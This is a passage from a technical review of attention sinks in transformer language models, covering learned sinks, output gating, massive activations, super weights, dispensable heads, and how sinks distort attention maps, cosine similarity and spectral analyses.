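In a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax. GPT-OSS adds a learned amount, $e^b$, with a separate number $b$ for each head:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

Miller's version sets $b = 0$. The extra term acts like a token with score $b$ and no value vector. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the weight on this term without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one.

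Suppose again that a head has 100 tokens that all score 0. Under ordinary softmax, it outputs the plain average of their values. If $b = 7.55$, then $e^b$ is about 1,900, so the real tokens together get 100/2,000, or 5%, of the weight. The output shrinks to 5% of the plain average without any token serving as a sink. If one token's score then rises to 12, that token gets 99% of the weight and the head is fully active. Miller's constant is less flexible because it fixes $b$ at 0. The 100 tokens would still get 99% of the weight, and the output would fall to 5% of the average only if every token scored about −7.5.

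A gate leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output instead:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = \Big(\sigma(x_i W_g) \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized vector at the current position, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate can be one number for the whole head or a separate number for each channel of its output. In the same example, the weights still sum to one and the head averages 100 value vectors. But if $x_i W_g$ is −2.94, the gate is 0.05, and the output again shrinks to a twentieth of its size.

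*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows that a sink with a zero value is itself a gate. The head's output equals the ordinary softmax average over the other tokens, multiplied by

$$1 - a_{i,\text{sink}} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{k \ne \text{sink}} e^{s_{ik}} - b\Big).$$

In an ordinary model, the first token's score takes the place of $b$. The three designs therefore have the same form but depend on different inputs. An output gate depends only on the vector at the current position. A learned $b$ is fixed, so the head's output depends on how strongly its query matches anything in the text. In an ordinary sink, the first token's score also varies with the query, so the output depends on both that score and the matches in the text. A learned $b$ seems better suited than an output gate to a head that looks for a match and does nothing when there is none, because the gate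 does not depend on the match scores.

Unlike an ordinary sink, the learned term is a parameter rather than a token, so it also cannot drop out of the cache or fall outside a limited attention window.

### First-token attention, peak activations and loss

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 30 variants of gated attention. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention, averaged over layers, and 83% in layer 21. With a gate on each head's output, these shares fell to 4.8% and 4%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) quotes another result from the same comparison, a drop in average peak activation from about 1,053 to about 94.

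Gating also improved predictions. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761 with a gate for each channel and to 5.792 with one gate per head. The per-channel gates add 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gain was smaller in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, where the researchers narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total size equal. After 3.5 trillion tokens, that model's perplexity was 6.130 with gates and 6.180 without.

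Two of the variants suggest that most of the improvement does not come from removing the sinks. In one, all heads shared the same gate values. Rizwan and colleagues report that this variant still gave the first token 30.1% of the attention, yet its perplexity was 5.801, which is 85% of the full improvement. Another variant added a function of the current vector to the head's output instead of multiplying the output by it. Adding a term cannot scale the output down, but perplexity still fell to 5.821. Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve sinks. The value and output matrices together form a single linear map of limited rank, and a gate between them makes the map nonlinear, which could account for most of the improvement.

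The gates also made training more stable. A 48-layer model without gates diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version did slightly better at that rate than at a lower one.

### Why a fixed gate is not enough

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in what the gate depends on.

| Gate | Sink heads | Largest activation | Perplexity |
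|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current vector, per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current vector, per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current vector, one for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Fixed, per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Fixed, per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Fixed, one for all heads | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
| Position only | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token's starting vector only | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

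The gating results are some of the best evidence for the no-op account, because the gates that fail serve as controls for the ones that work. A fixed gate can turn a head down permanently, but it cannot turn the head off for only some inputs. A gate that depends only on the token's starting vector can treat an apostrophe differently from a comma, but it cannot respond to context. A gate shared by all heads cannot silence some of them while others work. Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate and that gate responds to the current state of the computation, so the specific need that sinks meet is to turn individual heads off depending on context.

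The learned $b$ in GPT-OSS is also fixed, but it competes with scores that change from one input to the next, so it should not fail the way a fixed gate does.

The single gate for all heads nearly eliminated massive activations but left many sinks in place. Some changes to normalization do the same. The no-op account does not explain why the fixed gates roughly halved the largest activation. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these models, so sinks and massive activations can be removed without helping or hurting prediction much, at least after 100 billion training tokens.

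### First-token sinks that survive a learned sink

The evidence on learned sinks is less consistent. In their 2026 study of outliers, Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks on real tokens in GPT-OSS. They argue that the built-in sink also explains why the model has no massive activations.

In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned sink of the same kind in a ten-billion-parameter pilot model. It took most of the attention that would otherwise go to a sink in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the researchers left the learned sink out of their final design.

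That final design tests whether a model will keep a sink when the design doesn't require one. A small learned component selects at most 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query to attend to. Early versions always included the first block. When Lai and colleagues dropped that rule, the selector still chose the first block, and every head they plotted gave the first token a substantial share of its attention. So many queries select this block that the engineers had to split the work on it across processors.

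The partial failure may occur because the learned number is the same for every query, whereas a key can attract some queries more than others. The earlier experiments with an extra learned key do not establish whether this is the reason. The key fully displaced the first-token sink in Gu and colleagues' small models but not in Owen and colleagues' larger one, where the key's value was also learned instead of fixed at zero.

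GPT-OSS may not be entirely free of first-token sinks either. Yang and Song strengthened attention to the first token in its later full-attention layers by editing the residual stream earlier in the network. The edit could do this only if the heads in those layers still respond to the first token's key, despite having a learned alternative. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists DeepSeek-V4 alongside GPT-OSS as a model with a learned sink. Given MiniMax's result, we can't conclude from that design alone that DeepSeek-V4 has no first-token sink.

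### Broadcast sinks after gating

Gating is meant to reduce no-op sinks, but Fesser and colleagues found that it can increase broadcast sinks, which add a substantial shared vector to many tokens. In their 24-layer vision transformer, a gate on each head reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

A plausible reason is that gates make large sink values safer. Without gates, a head that often needs to output almost nothing must keep the sink's value small. With gates, the value can be large because the gate can block it wherever it would do harm. If so, some of the new sinks may broadcast less than their label suggests, because Fesser and colleagues classify sinks by the length of the value vector, which a gate applied after the weighted sum does not change.

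The researchers then built a separate route for shared information. It forms a weighted average $g$ of all the tokens in a layer and adds it to each token $i$ in proportion to a learned gate $\gamma_i$:

$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i + \gamma_i\, W g .$$

Because $g$ does not belong to any position, it cannot become an attention sink. In a two-layer toy model whose task is to copy one token's content to all the others, adding this route alone changed nothing, and one token still drew 91% of the attention in the second layer. The model used the new route only with an added penalty on the part of the attention output that all tokens share. The largest share of attention on any token then fell to 6%, while the error stayed about the same (0.144, against 0.140 without the penalty). Replacing $g$ with its value from another example moved the output in nearly the direction expected from that example's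 content, with a cosine similarity of 0.89.

This toy result limits what we can conclude from redesigned models. If a part disappears when the architecture offers a substitute, that is good evidence of what the part was for. But a part may remain only because gradient descent reached the old solution first and switching would not have reduced the loss. This could explain the first-token sinks in MiniMax's pilot.

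In the large vision model, the new route and its penalty reduced broadcast sinks to 0.04 per image but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.2% to 54.9%. Adding gating left 0.53 broadcast and 0.03 no-op sinks per image and raised accuracy to 60.6%. This combined model scored 61.0 on one standard test of labelling image regions, compared with 60.1 for the standard model and 59.5 for gating alone. The model with the fewest broadcast sinks was the worst of the four, so the number of sinks is a poor guide to quality.

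### Hybrid and gated models in late 2026

Many recent models use softmax attention in only some of their layers. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated softmax attention in the other 24. Rizwan and colleagues note that its technical report includes benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Their own experiments used models of about one million parameters, so they do not show how sinks behave in a model as large as Kimi K3. In these small models, gating did not reduce sinks as it does in larger models, but changing the training objective removed almost all of them.

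The 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues includes a more useful comparison, between models of two billion parameters.

| Attention | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Softmax with gates | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Linear | 510 | 1.933 |
| Hybrid | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Hybrid with gates | 1,100 | 1.921 |

The purely linear model has no softmax and no massive activations. The hybrid, with one softmax layer for every three linear ones, has a much higher peak. This fits the earlier finding that massive activations in hybrid models appear just before each softmax layer. The linear model still has outlier dimensions, as expected if they serve normalization instead of attention. To test that, the researchers added a gate after each RMSNorm, so that the model could shrink a block's input without enlarging a channel. The peak fell from 510 to 110 in the linear model and from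 2,800 to 430 in the gated softmax model, and the loss improved slightly in both. But 430 is still far from ordinary, so the gates only partly replace outlier dimensions.

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) compared the attention output before and after the gate in a gated model with about one billion parameters. Before the gate, the main pattern of variation across positions often matched the pattern of attention to the most-attended tokens. After the gate, the match was much weaker. Patterns closely aligned with those tokens kept 74% of their standardized variance, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. When the researchers averaged the gate over channels, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so most of the selective effect depends on gating each channel separately.

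The study by Kim and colleagues shows that an attention map describes a gated head less well than an ordinary one, because the gate acts after the map. It does not show that strong sinks survive in gated models. The study counts a token as a sink if it receives at least half as much attention as the most-attended token in its layer, so every layer has a sink by definition. The gate also removed over 95% of the raw energy from both kinds of pattern, and the difference between them appears only after standardization.

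The gate also scales down the gradients that reach the first token's value vector. If massive activations grow in response to those gradients, as Chen, Lin and Yao propose, this would help explain why gating reduces massive activations along with sinks.

### The switch that remains

With a suitable gate on every head, the first token and the massive activations that give it a constant key mostly lose their special role. Both were ways of switching heads off, which the gate now does. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* measured how far open each head is on average, using the attention weight outside the sink for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and the explicit gate for Qwen3-Next. In all three models, some heads were consistently open and many were nearly closed. Models trained from scratch with each design developed the same imbalance early in training. These averages are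 only a rough guide to what a head contributes, because larger output weights can make up for a nearly closed gate. Still, they provide no evidence that heads become evenly active once the sink is gone.

In a gated model, researchers can read the gate directly, without first checking whether a sink's value vector is small. They still have to explain why the gate opens or closes by finding whatever writes to the directions that $W_g$ responds to, just as in GPT-2 they have to find the neurons that raise a head's attention to BOS. Those directions can carry information about the text, so an explicit gate is no more separate from content than the neurons are.

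A learned sink is only one number per head, but it changes which parts of the attention score matter. *Heads of Security* notes that adding the same amount to every token's score has no effect in ordinary softmax but shifts attention between the tokens and a learned sink. The two key-bias terms that cancel out in the GPT-2 circuit would therefore matter in a model with a learned sink, and an analysis that dropped them could miss what activates the head.

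## How much of a network is housekeeping?

In Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, housekeeping can involve nearly all of the heads or one weight in seven billion, depending on what one counts. Gu and colleagues counted the model's sink heads. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads attended in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. The table combines their figures with results on idle heads and critical weights from studies described below. The row on zeroed heads is for Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 1,024 heads.

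| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Heads that give the first token over 30% of their attention | 97.5% |
| Attention that goes to sink tokens | 59.8% |
| Heads that can be zeroed on a typical exam question (Llama 3.1 8B) | 17.1% |
| Positions where the median head puts at least 90% of its attention on sinks | 3.8% |
| Tokens with extremely long vectors | 2 of 2,048 |
| Channels that the most critical weight writes to | 1 of 4,096 |
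| Weights whose removal alone ruins the model | 1 of about 7 billion |

The studies used different texts and probably different releases of Mistral-7B, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Counting sink heads

Gu and colleagues' measure, the sink ratio, starts from the average attention that a head gives to the first token. If $a_{i1}$ is the weight from position $i$ to the first token in a text of $T$ tokens, the average is

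$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1},$$

and the sink ratio is the share of heads for which $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. They concede that no principle fixes the threshold, and chose 0.3 partly because counts with stricter thresholds fall faster as the text gets longer. Length affects $\alpha$ even without a sink, since early positions have few tokens to choose from. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an $\alpha$ of 7.4% at 64 tokens and 0.4% at 2,048.

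A head just above a 30% threshold still spends almost 70% of its attention elsewhere, so a high sink ratio does not mean that most heads are idle. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues found sinks in 93.7% of heads at a threshold of 30%, while Barbero and colleagues found them in 46% at a threshold of 80%. Barbero and colleagues also write that BOS receives almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, but this seems to come from the 78% of heads above their threshold. That share of heads guarantees only that BOS receives at least about 62% of the attention (0.78 × 0.8).

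The sink ratio also depends on the text. Mistral-7B's ratio fell to 75% on random tokens, and to zero when Gu and colleagues repeated a single token 64 times. Repetition also reduced the ratio to zero in two Llama models, but only to 62% in GPT-2 XL. In Mistral and Llama models, a repeated token has the same vector at every position if no other token comes before it. All the copies develop massive activations, and attention spreads out over them. GPT-2 adds a different learned embedding at each position, so its first token remains distinct.

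### Counting attention and tokens

Oskin's figure of 59.8% measures the share of attention going to sinks instead of counting heads. The share ranged from 35% to 84% across layers. Oskin defined sinks broadly, including BOS, newlines, the first 64 positions of the passage and any other token that took over 5% of the passage's attention. Some of the first 64 tokens may matter to later ones, so the figure could be somewhat too high.

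Most heads seldom abstain. Oskin counts a head as abstaining at a position if at least 90% of its attention goes to sinks. The median head abstains at 3.8% of positions, and only a quarter of heads abstain at more than 22.6%. Much of the attention on sinks therefore comes from heads that are also attending to something else. If the sink's value vector is near zero, giving it 60% of the attention reduces the head's output to about 40% of what it would otherwise be.

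Sink tokens are rare under a strict definition, but a looser one can cover most of the input. At layer 2 of Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the BOS vector was 614 times the median length and the first newline's was 712 times, while later newlines were ordinary. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, compared two definitions in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. The usual criterion for massive activations typically picked out one token per layer. A criterion developed for vision-language models is applied to a few chosen channels and requires a value at least 20 times the root mean square of the token's vector. In the deeper layers, most tokens met this second criterion, including those showing the helicopter that the question was about.

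With 3,584 channels, that criterion requires only that one channel hold 11% of the vector's squared length. The channels it is applied to in this model are also outlier dimensions, so it does not single out the few tokens with massive activations.

### The attention that does not go to sinks

Oskin sorted the remaining attention in Mistral-7B into twelve operations by the position of the attended token. Together, these operations cover 82.7% of it. About half of the non-sink attention goes to the current token and the 64 before it, and 18.4% goes to content words further back. Another 12% or so goes to copying, continuing repeated sequences, and structural cues such as the start of a sentence.

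The last 17.3% goes to distant function words, such as articles and commas. Oskin argues that heads park attention there much as they do on sinks. If that is right, the parked share of all attention rises from 60% to about 67%.

The 82.7% figure is weaker evidence that we understand these heads than it may seem. Five of the twelve operations are just ranges of distance, and a sixth covers all content words beyond 64 tokens, so nearly any attention pattern that avoided distant function words would score well. Oskin did not ablate heads to test the labels.

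The census also gives reason to doubt that heads are the right unit to count. In the median head, the most common operation accounts for only 23% of non-sink attention. Oskin classes 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse mixtures, so few of them would fit a division into housekeeping heads and task heads.

### Heads that are idle on one input

To find out which heads a model can do without at a given moment, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of scoring inactivity. Six of the scores use the following quantities:

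- the head's average attention to the first token
- the average entropy of its attention weights, which is low when a few tokens take most of the weight
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all its value vectors
- the length of its output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

The other six divide each quantity by its average over the heads in the same layer. The most successful score was the average output length relative to the layer,

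$$s_h = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert o_i^{(h)}\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert o_i^{(h')}\rVert},$$

where $o_i^{(h)}$ is the weighted sum of values that head $h$ computes at position $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens and $H$ the number of heads in the layer. With a threshold of 0.1, a head counts as inactive if its output is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

The researchers tested the scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On each forward pass, they scored every head and zeroed those beyond the threshold. Across 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, they could zero an average of 12.2% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they selected heads by their attention to the first token instead, they could zero only 4.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 17.1% and 8.6%. An earlier version of the study, *Using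 Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, reported that more than 14% of heads could be zeroed.

The 12.2% is a little optimistic because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model. In three of the 14 models, attention to the first token did slightly better than any of the eleven.

Attention weights can miss an idle head because its output also depends on the value vectors. A head can divide its attention among several tokens with short value vectors and still output almost nothing. The clearest case is OLMo 2 7B Instruct, where the researchers had to lower the threshold to 7.7% to select 15% of heads on MMLU by their attention to the first token. On a set of questions about everyday physics, the threshold was 26.5%, and the selected heads shifted from late layers to early ones. At Gu and colleagues' threshold of 30%, at most 15% of this model's heads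 would have a first-token sink on either set, yet the researchers could zero 19.5% when they selected heads by output score. The output score's threshold stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 on all three question sets tested.

However, the size of a head's output doesn't fully determine whether the head can be zeroed. The share of heads that could be zeroed was 8.3% in the base version of OLMo 2 7B and 19% to 21% in versions with further training, although that training barely changed the distribution of scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 17.1% in the base model to 11.0% in the instruction-tuned one.

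### Heads that are idle on every input

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose different heads on each pass, so their result does not mean that 12% of a model's heads could be permanently deleted. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried permanent deletion in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They ranked heads by their attention to BOS on MMLU, then set the output weights of the highest-ranked heads to zero without retraining the model.

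Deleting one strong sink head at a time hardly changed MMLU accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 4B. The effects of deleting many together varied by model and test. Deleting 12.5% of heads lowered Qwen3 4B's average on eight multiple-choice tests only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma 3 12B's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.5% to 66.7% when the same share was deleted. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting 25% of heads lowered the multiple-choice average from 67.3% to 63.1% and raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55.

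The GSM8K result for Qwen3 4B is strong evidence against Sok and colleagues' description of these heads as redundant. Some of the deleted heads may be idle on exam questions but active in multi-step arithmetic, just as one head in Llama 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia but active on code. Alternatively, small errors may build up over a long answer. In either case, multiple-choice accuracy is a poor test of whether a head is idle on every input.

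The choice of test also affects which method of selecting heads looks best. Wanda-SP, which selects heads using weights and activations, left Llama 3.1 8B with a perplexity of only 10.75 after the same 25% reduction, but with a lower multiple-choice average of 57.2%.

A head that can be deleted safely may still be doing useful work. If two heads do the same job, the model may cope with losing either one but not both. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers pruned 79% of the attention heads in a six-layer translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. The paper argues that such redundancy makes models robust to the failure of single components.

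*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) makes a different objection to calling sink heads redundant. ALiBi encodes position by lowering attention scores as the distance between tokens grows. The paper reports that reinitializing collapsed sink heads and training them briefly restored functional attention. It distinguishes a head that contributes little now from one that could never contribute, and deletion experiments test only whether a head contributes now.

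### Similar sinks, opposite effects

Yoo and colleagues removed the heads of Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and measured accuracy on AVHBench, which tests whether a model confuses what it hears in a video with what it sees. Removing a head in layer 15 with 76% of its attention on the sink raised the overall score by 1.36%. Removing a head in layer 14 with 75% on the sink lowered the score by 1.76%, and removing one in layer 24 with 78% lowered it by 3.91%.

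The published examples are among the larger effects in a sweep of many heads, and the paper gives no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the gains. Still, the losses are hard to reconcile with a rule that any head with a strong sink is dispensable. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the sink's value vector acts as a bias shared by all tokens. Some of these sinks would then be broadcasts, which look the same as no-ops in an attention map.

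They also removed the sink while leaving the heads in place, by zeroing the largest entry of the sink's key, which sent most of its attention to other tokens. Accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. In another model, SALMONN2+, accuracy on a second set fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. The researchers conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information. The no-op account also predicts these drops, and its explanation is simpler: the redirected attention brings in content the heads had been keeping out.

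An experiment in Mistral-7B supports this simpler reading. Oskin took the attention that a head gives to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this did more harm than zeroing the head. A sink can therefore carry no content and still be needed for stability, because it keeps the head from adding noise. If a head outputs almost nothing on some input, the model can do without that head there, but it cannot safely keep the head and remove the sink. For example, Barbero and colleagues had small models that depended on BOS, and the models' predictions collapsed without it.

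### A single critical weight

The "super weight", at the other extreme from counts of heads, is a single parameter whose removal can wreck a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one such weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than the super weight, left accuracy at 69.2% and perplexity at 6.08.

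Super weights are part of the circuitry that produces massive activations. Each is a single entry in the matrix that maps a feed-forward block's neurons back to the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 to channel 2533 in the second layer. The massive values appear in that layer, and channel 2533 is one of the model's two massive channels. In Mistral-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7310 to channel 2070. Most of the models examined had three or fewer super weights, and none had more than six.

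Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%. When they restored the activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy rose to 50.1%, recovering about 43% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the restored score matches the original to the second decimal place, which could be a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity was still 721 with the activation restored. The super weight acts on its channel at every token, so it evidently has effects beyond the massive activation.

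Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the locations Yu and colleagues had identified. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight raised perplexity from 8.08 to infinity and cut accuracy on school science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

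Zeroing the two largest weights in each of five other models had no effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. This does not follow, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that the critical weight need not be the largest. They locate super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and the five models may have super weights that a search by size would miss.

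### Defensible estimates

A reasonable estimate is that about 60% of attention in Mistral-7B goes to sinks when the model reads prose. Tests of 14 models on exam questions suggest that roughly 6% to 21% of attention heads are idle at any one time. Idle heads make up a much smaller share of the whole network. Attention holds only about a sixth of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B, so 17% of its heads hold about 3% of the model's weights.

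There is no comparable figure for heads that are idle on every input. A sound estimate would require the same heads to stay dispensable across code, mathematics, long documents and several languages. Qwen3 4B's heads already fail that requirement on mathematics.

A model's loss cannot be divided into shares for each of its parts. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing Mistral-7B's massive activations ruins its predictions, while replacing them with their averages does no harm. The same few values therefore account for all of the model's performance or none of it, depending on the replacement. The damage from removing each part also doesn't add up to 100%, because removing any one of several parts can ruin the whole model.

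Feed-forward blocks hold most of the weights, but none of these studies counts how many of their neurons do housekeeping. Those blocks contain the neurons that switch attention heads off and regulate confidence, so counts based on attention cannot be extended to the whole network.

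## How housekeeping misleads attention maps, gradients and ablations

Estimates of how much of a network does housekeeping vary widely, partly because housekeeping distorts the methods used to make them. Anyone who reads an attention map, compares token vectors or patches a component of a language model has to deal with sinks and massive activations, even when studying something else.

### Attention maps

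An attention map shows a head's weights, but the head's output depends on those weights multiplied by the values. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a sink whose value vector has length 0.02, and spreads the other 0.05 over tokens whose values have length 1. The sink adds a vector of length 0.019, while the other tokens together can add one of length 0.05 if their values point the same way. The sink has 19 times the weight of everything else in the map, but it may contribute less than half as much to the output.

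Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the weighted vectors instead. They write a head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O ,$$

and score each token by the length of $a_{ij} f(x_j)$. They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. By weight alone, the heads attend heavily to punctuation and to BERT's special tokens, such as the separator between paragraphs. By weighted length, these tokens contribute little. For the separator, the rank correlation between its weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Heads therefore tend to give the separator the most weight where it has the least to add, which is early evidence for the no-op account.

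The correction is also useful beyond attention sinks. In BERT, common words have shorter transformed vectors than rare words, although common words' attention weights are no lower. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights alone did.

But weighted length leaves out direction. Two long contributions can cancel out, and a broadcast sink scores high even if it adds the same vector on every input. Weighted length also doesn't measure how much a sink reduces the weight on other tokens. Without its sink, the head in the example would give the other tokens twenty times as much weight, which the contribution of 0.019 doesn't show.

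Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether the most-attended tokens matter. They used Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps and processes the text and the image together. At each step, they blocked all attention to the token that received the most in each head of layer 12. This token received 9.5% of the head's attention on average. Over 553 prompts, the standard score for how well an image matches its prompt changed by −0.0005, well within the 0.002 that they treated as negligible. Predicted human preference did not fall.

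The images themselves changed considerably. When the researchers blocked the same token in every head, the perceptual distance from the original image was 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a random token. Blocking 10 or 50 tokens also lowered one measure of predicted preference more than blocking random ones did. Wu and Summa are right that a token can receive a lot of attention without being needed for the image to match the prompt, but "non-functional", which they sometimes call such tokens, is too strong. They also blocked attention in at most three layers, so other layers could have compensated. Nearly all the blocked tokens were text tokens, and the researchers did not check whether these were padding or meaningful words, so some may not be sinks in the usual sense. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that it is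 also unclear how far such findings transfer to image generators that produce one token at a time.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers often judge how alike two tokens are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Take two vectors with 768 channels. One channel holds 30 in both, and the other 767 hold independent noise with a variance of 1. The shared channel contributes 900 to the dot product, the others contribute about zero, and each vector's squared length is about 1,667, so

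$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{900}{900+767} \approx 0.54 .$$

The two tokens look moderately similar although they share only a constant.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured this effect in four older transformers. The cosine is a sum with one term per channel, $u_k v_k/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, so they could average each channel's share over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one channel contributed over 99% of it.

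A constant channel raises every cosine, but a channel that varies between tokens can also determine which pairs look most alike. Removing one channel from layer 11 of BERT changed the cosines so much that the new ones explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. Channels that dominate similarity can still have little effect on the model's behaviour. Zeroing them in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between their effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT, which fits Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that BERT depends on its outlier dimensions.

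The simplest correction is to standardize each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Earlier work had suggested that the last layers of these models lose word meaning, but after standardization they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant channels also vary a lot. Comparing the rank order of the channels helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing.

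Standardizing gives every channel equal weight, whether or not the network uses it. It can also nearly remove a channel with a massive activation from comparisons between ordinary tokens. A single value of 2,600 among 2,048 tokens gives a channel a standard deviation of about 57. If the other values are below 1 in magnitude, dividing by 57 leaves differences of less than 0.04 between them. Calculating the mean and standard deviation without the sink tokens avoids this problem.

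### Spectra

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the activation vectors of a text's tokens. Its squared singular values, $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$, divide the total squared length of these vectors among perpendicular directions. In the middle layers of many language models, one direction holds nearly all of this total, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the network compresses information there.

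Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one huge token is enough to produce this pattern. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The proof is short. By definition, $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ for any vector $v$ of length one. If $v$ points along the first token's vector, the first row contributes $M$ and the other rows contribute $\alpha R$. The total is $M+R$, so the top direction holds at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$ of it. In a text of 2,048 tokens, if the first vector is 500 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.2%, even when $\alpha$ is zero.

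Removing the first feed-forward block's output at the BOS token in LLaMA3 8B confirmed the cause. The entropy of the spectrum, which is low when one direction dominates, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M, similar ablations removed the compression but not the sinks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of a transformer compress its representations, but their theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Its bound holds however varied the other tokens are, so a dominant singular value is not evidence that those tokens have lost information. A better test would drop the sink's row from $X$ and recompute the spectrum, which leaves the network's computation unchanged. Outlier dimensions can still dominate the remaining rows, so the analyst should also subtract the average of those rows.

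### Gradients through a saturated softmax

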